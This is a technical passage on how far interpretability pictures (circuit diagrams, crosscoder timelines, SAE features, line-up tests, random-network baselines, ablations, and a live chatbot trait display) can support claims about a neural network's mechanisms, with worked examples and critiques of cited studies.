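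Averages can hide families completely. Consider two networks, each with circuits for four prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, d, e | a, d, e |
| Network 2 | a, b, d | a, b, e | a, c, d | a, c, e |

In both networks, component a appears on every prompt and each of the other four components appears on half of them. Reuse at $P=50\%$ is therefore 100% for both, and their combined diagrams show the same five components. But Network 1 has two families of prompts, one using b with c and the other using d with e. Network 2 never uses b with c, and seems to use either b or c and, separately, either d or e. The combined diagram is also misleading for both networks because no prompt uses more than three of the five components.

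### Displays for many prompts

The simplest display is a bar chart of each component's presence rate. It should show the rate on matched controls beside the rate on task prompts. Stating how many components the method kept per prompt also helps, since keeping more raises the rates. Presence rates don't measure the strength of an effect, so a component whose effect falls from 0.9 to 0.2 can have the same bar before and after. A strip of dots showing the component's effect on every prompt, including effects below the cut-off, would show the fall. It would also show effects of opposite sign, which cancel in an average across prompts as they do across token positions.

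A core-and-periphery diagram draws the common components in the centre and the rest around them. The key needs to state how many conditions a component must appear in to count as common, because in Pythia-1.4B moving from "all five conditions" to "at least three" changed the core from nearly useless to nearly sufficient. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoid choosing a single threshold with a stacked bar showing how many connections appear in exactly one, two, three, four or five conditions. If the extraction is repeated on inputs of the same kind, one can also fade the connections that don't recur. Of the connections found in only one frequency band, 87% to 93% appeared in just one of the three extractions, so most of that part of the periphery would be faint.

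One way to look for families is to draw a grid with a row and a column for every prompt, and colour each cell by how much the two prompts' circuits overlap. With similar prompts sorted together, Network 1 would show two solid blocks, while Network 2 would not. Each block can then have its own small diagram, with every component in the same position in each diagram. These small multiples preserve the combinations that an average loses. They should include the most typical prompt in each family and at least one that fits badly, chosen by a stated rule, because hand-picked examples tend to make families look more distinct than they are.

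A role-by-prompt table shows what a component does, and not only whether it appears. Li and Subramani made one for the three attention heads that were in the circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. They recorded where each head attended from the last token, using 16 prompts per task. Averaged over the tasks, the attention weights were:

| Head | Start-of-text marker | Body of the prompt | Last token |
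|---|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| L9H21 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| L15H18 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

The remaining attention went to other parts of the template. L4H10 mostly attends to the start-of-text marker, whatever the task. L15H18 puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the "true" and "false" values in logic, and 47% on the names in IOI, but the average shows only that it attends to the prompt. The full version of the table has a separate row for each task, with grey cells where a task has no token of that type.

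Even the full table doesn't show whether L15H18 does one job or several. "Attends to the tokens that matter" describes the head in all three tasks, but it might copy different information in each. Swapping its output between two prompts of the same task, then doing the same for another task, would show what information it passes on in each.

Pooling results from several models can create a pattern that none of them has. Across all five Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the share of connections common to every condition and the size of the circuit relative to the model, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01. The small models had both larger shares of common connections and relatively larger circuits, which produced the pooled trend. A scatter plot with a separate panel or colour for each model shows that the trend comes from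 differences between models.

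## What a picture of a network can establish

Suppose a crosscoder timeline has a line that stays near zero for half of training and then climbs steeply. The line belongs to feature 3,051, whose top examples are all dates, and the caption reads "The network acquires a date detector at step 50,000 of 100,000". The example and all its numbers are invented, but the inference is a common one. It runs from a change in the picture to a change in the network's mechanism, and it needs five premises:

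1. The picture is faithful to the measurement.
2. The measurement tracks the component.
3. The component is the same in both views.
4. The difference is larger than noise would produce.
5. The component matters to the network's output.

One false premise is enough to break the inference.

### From the line to the feature

Redrawing the figure from the raw numbers tests the first premise. If a change disappears under another reasonable scale, spacing or smoothing, it came from the drawing. In the example, the software had drawn a smooth curve through checkpoints 10,000 steps apart. Plotted as separate dots, the norm is low at step 50,000 and high at step 60,000. The dots still show a rise, but not how steep it was, because nobody measured the norm between those steps. Redrawing reveals only the distortions caused by choices that someone thinks to vary. A UMAP map also has no undistorted flat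 version to compare it with, so one has to check distances in the original space.

The second premise can fail even if the drawing is perfect, because the crosscoder may have picked up the feature late, as the section on timelines explained. A linear probe trained at each checkpoint to tell dates from other numbers gives these results:

| Step | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
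| Decoder norm, as a share of its maximum | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Probe accuracy on new text (chance is 50%) | 50% | 52% | 71% | 90% | 94% |

The probe improves mostly between steps 30,000 and 50,000, which suggests that the timeline places the change too late. But a probe learns any pattern that helps it classify. If most dates in the sample contain a month name, the probe may have learned to detect those names, and the feature may have formed later than the probe's improvement suggests. Testing the probe on dates without month names, such as 12/05/1997, would help to settle this.

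Such a check is needed even when an SAE reconstructs activations well, because it can do so using mostly the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows this with artificial activations whose true features are known. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 features, and the SAEs had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real text.

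On the third premise, the crosscoder gives feature 3,051 the same number throughout training, but another feature may have served the same function earlier. Researchers can search for features that fired on the same tokens before step 50,000. If feature 880, which responds to numbers in general, was active on 95% of those tokens, and its norm halves as the new feature's norm rises, then "the network began to treat dates differently from other numbers" is a better description than "a date detector emerged". This search can refute the claim that the feature had no predecessor. However, what counts as a predecessor depends on a similarity cut-off, and no experiment can prove that 0.7 is right and 0.5 is wrong. The best available option is to report whether the conclusion holds at both.

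### Null comparisons

The fourth premise requires null comparisons. These repeat an analysis in conditions where the claimed effect should be absent, to measure how large a difference the method produces anyway.

The simplest check is to retrain the crosscoder with new seeds. Paulo and Belrose found seed dependence in three language models, on two datasets and with several types of SAE, so one dictionary is a poor basis for a claim about training. If four out of five new crosscoders contain a close match for feature 3,051, and its norm rises between steps 40,000 and 60,000 in all four, the result is unlikely to be a fluke. But all the crosscoders share a method, and agreement between seeds can't reveal a bias they have in common. In the readout timelines described earlier, for instance, new seeds barely changed the share of persistent features, but a new sparsity setting changed it drastically.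 Retraining the crosscoder also provides no evidence about other networks, which would require retraining the network itself.

Checking a feature on held-out inputs guards against selection effects. Feature 3,051 attracted attention because it had the most striking line out of 32,768. If no feature had changed, and each measured change in average activation were independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest of 32,768 such values would typically be about 0.4. That is four standard deviations, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a change if the feature were considered alone. On new text, the expected change for that feature would be zero.

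A decoder norm is harder to check in this way because it comes from the crosscoder's weights and stays the same whatever text one plots. A held-out test requires training another crosscoder on different text. New text from the same collection also shares the old text's quirks, so some of it should come from another collection.

Maps and probes that use labels need a further check, because with enough dimensions they can separate groups that don't differ. Course slides published by CUSO (2015), a group of Swiss universities, show a projection of 48 wasps, 12 from each of four types, based on 40 randomly chosen gene measurements. The projection was the one that best separated the types. Even if the measurements were pure noise, their best linear combination would account for an average of 85% (40/47) of the variation in any yes-or-no label for the wasps.

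*Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* (Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem in data with few observations and many variables. *High dimensionality* (2019) gives a more extreme example, with 2,000 genes measured in 62 tissue samples. The researchers chose an arrangement in advance, with tumour and normal samples apart, and the data have a projection that resembles it. Interpretability datasets can easily be this small relative to their number of dimensions. With 500 sentences and a 768-dimensional residual stream, some projection will almost certainly separate any two groups of sentences perfectly.

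The remedy is to shuffle the labels among the inputs and repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of projection. If $b$ of $B$ shuffled versions separate the groups at least as well as the real one, then

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

Sentences from one document tend to resemble one another, so if each document has a single label, the permutation test should shuffle labels between whole documents. Shuffling them between individual sentences makes the null too easy to reject. A small $p$ also doesn't explain the separation, which may have arisen because the sentences with dates were longer.

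### Picking the real plot from a line-up

People can compare a real plot with shuffled versions by eye. *The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024) describes a coloured map of states hidden among 24 maps with the same values shuffled between states. If someone picks the real map as the most distinct of the 25, $p$ is 1/25, or 0.04. This test, called a line-up, works only if the viewer hasn't already seen the real plot. Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014) propose line-ups to guard against seeing patterns in random noise. They also propose a "Rorschach", which contains only null plots and helps analysts learn how much structure can seem to appear in noise.

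With several viewers, $p$ is the probability that at least as many would pick the real plot by chance as actually did. In an example from *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014), 12 of 72 viewers picked the real plot out of 20, compared with 3.6 expected by chance. If their choices were independent, $p$ would be about 0.0002, but they are not fully independent because everyone sees the same 19 null plots, one of which may happen to look odd. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) adjusts the calculation for this dependence. A statistically significant pattern can still be hard to see, as it was for the five in six viewers who failed to pick the real plot.

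Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, compared line-ups with conventional tests. They recruited 443 people online, who made 7,974 evaluations of 1,152 line-ups. The plots showed the errors left over by a statistical model. In most line-ups, one plot came from a model with a fault and the other 19 were what a correct model would produce. The main comparison gave these detection rates:

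| Fault in the model | Conventional test | Line-up |
|---|---|---|
| A curve that the model missed | 69% | 32% |
| Errors more spread out in some places than others | 76% | 56% |

Li and colleagues regard the lower sensitivity of line-ups as an advantage, because the conventional tests also rejected models with faults too small to matter. For networks, lower sensitivity also means that viewers' failure to find the real plot is weak evidence that nothing changed.

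A line-up for the date feature could have 20 panels, each with the ten lines that rise most. One panel would come from the real crosscoder and the other 19 from the null crosscoders described earlier, with activations shuffled among all the checkpoints. All the panels need the same colours. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out that giving the real data a different colour builds the difference into the design, so nobody can test whether viewers would have noticed it.

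Training 19 extra crosscoders takes a lot of compute. Shuffling also removes every difference between checkpoints, including any overall change in the size of the activations, so viewers might recognise the real panel from that change alone. Scaling the activations to the same average size at every checkpoint before shuffling would remove this clue. Even then, a correct choice would show only that the checkpoints differ, not that a date feature emerged.

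### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

The usual null model for claims about learning is a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it images of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions. According to the 2025 paper, feature attribution, probing, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce similarly plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

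The most relevant experiment here is by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, mainly using 100 million tokens of text. For each model, they compared five cases:

- the trained network
- the same network at step 0
- a network with new random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
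- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding left in place
- a control, in which the trained network received fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding

A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the fuzzing test explained earlier scored the descriptions.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control's were close to chance. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. The scores probably overlapped because a random network still gives each token a recognisable vector. An SAE can then find a feature for a particular word, and a language model can describe that feature accurately, even though the network has learned nothing.

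The features' activation patterns fit this explanation. Features of the random networks tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, whereas features of the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs trained on normal and randomised versions of Pythia-70M and found only slight similarity between their features. It also attributes this similarity to simple properties of the text.

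Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average description score doesn't show that SAEs have found anything extra in trained networks. They leave open the possibility that SAEs do. Their result may also depend on the data. They cite work on chess games in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

The type of random network matters too. On several measures, the networks with redrawn weights were closer to the trained network than the step-0 network was. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights, and redrawing keeps the size they have after training. Someone who compared the trained network only with step 0 could therefore mistake a change in the size of the weights for learning.

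An untrained network is a weak null for the date feature. Beating it would show that training produced the feature at some point, but not that it did so halfway through training. A checkpoint from shortly before the rise is a stricter test.

### What an intervention adds

A feature can pass all these tests and still have no effect on the output, which would make the fifth premise false. For example, other features might detect the date, activate feature 3,051 and separately determine the next word. Feature 3,051 would then predict the output well, but removing it would change nothing. Intervention evidence is therefore stronger than correlation, because ablation can detect this and correlation can't.

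In the example, when researchers replace the feature's activation at step 60,000 with values from other texts, the loss on words that follow dates rises by 0.05 nats. Doing the same to 100 random features that are equally active on dates raises it by at most 0.004. This comparison is necessary because removing almost anything raises the loss somewhat.

Small effects are harder to interpret because of the backup heads mentioned in the first section. Suppose head A adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and head B adds 3 but only when A is missing. Ablating A alone lowers the score by only 1, and ablating B alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers it by 4.

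Ablating the heads in pairs would reveal the backup, but 1,000 heads form 499,500 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two heads. Holding B at its normal output while ablating A takes less compute and gives the full effect of 4. However, this measures what A normally contributes, not what the network would do without A.

Large effects can mislead as well, because ablation can push a network into states it never normally reaches. Suppose one feature marks singular subjects and another marks plural ones, so their activations are always (1, 0) or (0, 1). On a singular subject, zeroing the first feature gives (0, 0). If both kinds of subject are equally common, setting both features to their averages gives (0.5, 0.5). Neither state occurs on ordinary text, and later layers may respond to them in ways unrelated to grammatical number.

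Copying both values from a plural sentence gives (0, 1). This is an ordinary state for these two features, but it may still conflict with the rest of the activation, which comes from a singular sentence. The inflated ablation effects from massive activations, described earlier, are a real example of this problem.

Even a precise, successful edit doesn't prove that the edited features are the network's own units. One of the tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* was to change one fact about a city, such as the country that Paris is in, while leaving others alone, such as the language people speak there. The procedure learned which features to copy over from another city. With BatchTopK SAEs, the scores at the higher activity levels tested were:

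| Decoder directions | Editing score |
|---|---|
| learned normally | about 0.72–0.74 |
| kept close to random starting directions | up to 0.78 |
| fixed at random directions | 0.57–0.62 |

The dictionaries had 73,728 features, so the procedure could probably find a combination that worked even if the individual features meant little. The safest conclusion about the date feature is that the network at step 60,000 uses something in that direction when it predicts the text after a date. This mechanism may not be fundamentally new, since different circuits can do the same computation and the network could have made the same predictions earlier through feature 880.

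### A live display of a chatbot's traits

Some displays have the more practical aim of helping people anticipate what a system will do. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested one with 246 people in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, which first appeared in May 2026 as *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*. The display covered six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, in a chatbot that ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

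For each trait, the researchers subtracted the average activation on responses showing its opposite from the average on responses showing the trait. The difference is a trait vector $v$. If $a$ is the activation at the last token of the user's message, the trait's score before rescaling is

$$s=\frac{a\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

Each participant had two ten-minute chats, the first without a display. For the second, 81 participants again had no display, 85 saw a static chart calculated from the chatbot's instructions, and 80 saw a chart that changed after every message. The changing version also had cues marking the largest shifts and a panel showing each trait's history. Participants rated the six traits before and after each chat, and their error was the typical distance between their ratings and the activation scores, on a scale from −1 to 1.

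Without a display, the error in the first session was about 0.6 to 0.7, and chatting with the model did not reduce it. In the second session, people with either display had errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than people with none on the main measure, which compared the final ratings with the average scores over the whole chat. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the changing display than with the static one (p = 0.037), but the changing display had no significant advantage when the researchers used the scores from the start or end of the chat instead.

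The paper also gives an average error of 0.33 for people with a display, but this is hard to reconcile with the effect size. A fall from about 0.65 to 0.33 would equal 0.36 standard deviations only if the standard deviation were about 0.9. The highest error with a display was 1.2, and errors between 0 and 1.2 can't have a standard deviation that large. The modest standardised effects are probably a better guide than this average.

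Participants without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046), although they were no more accurate. Confidence did not rise significantly among those with a display. Karny and colleagues conclude that the display reduces overconfidence. That may be right, but a barely significant rise in one group and no significant rise in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

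A more basic limitation of the accuracy results is that the display and the answer key used the same activation scores. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation and couldn't just copy one reading. But someone who roughly averaged the readings would score well even if the readings didn't describe the chatbot's behaviour.

One participant ignored the changing display, judged the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" from its replies, and gave it the maximum empathy rating. The activation score averaged −0.38, so the study counted the rating as a large error, but the participant may have been right about the replies and the score wrong. Independent raters who read the transcripts without seeing the scores could settle such cases. The researchers checked that the scores followed the trait levels requested in the chatbot's instructions ($R^2$ of at least 0.90),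 but they didn't check the scores from the participants' conversations.

Even if the display helped people predict real behaviour, that would not show that it depicts the mechanism. A barometer helps people predict rain, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. To test whether the sycophancy vector is part of what makes the chatbot flatter people, researchers would have to change the activation along that vector during a conversation, see whether the flattery changes, and compare the result with changes along random vectors. This test would have the same limits as other interventions. A reliable indicator may still be enough for a user who only wants a warning.

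### Pictures that only suggest what to test

Researchers make many pictures before they have a hypothesis, and these pictures shouldn't have to satisfy all five premises. A numerical test can detect only what someone has decided to measure. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the conventional test for missed curves did much worse on one especially wavy pattern because the test's recommended setting was meant for simpler curves. Viewers didn't need to know the shape in advance, although they also found complex curves harder to see. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) makes the related argument that one visual comparison can check many expectations at once, including some that analysts don't fully understand until the data violate them.

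An exploratory picture can therefore be useful even if it is poor evidence. The activation atlas that seemed to show a baseball inside a shark did not prove anything about the classifier, but it led to an experiment on photographs that did. The timeline of feature 3,051 had the wrong date and an overconfident caption, yet without it nobody would have looked for when the network began to separate dates from other numbers. Such pictures are worth making even if most of the leads fail, because a map often takes far less work than a well-controlled ablation study.

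An idea that came from a picture needs to be tested on different data, such as a new sample of text or a second training run. It also helps to record every map and setting tried, including the uninteresting ones, because a pattern found in one of 40 maps deserves less confidence than one found in the first map tried.
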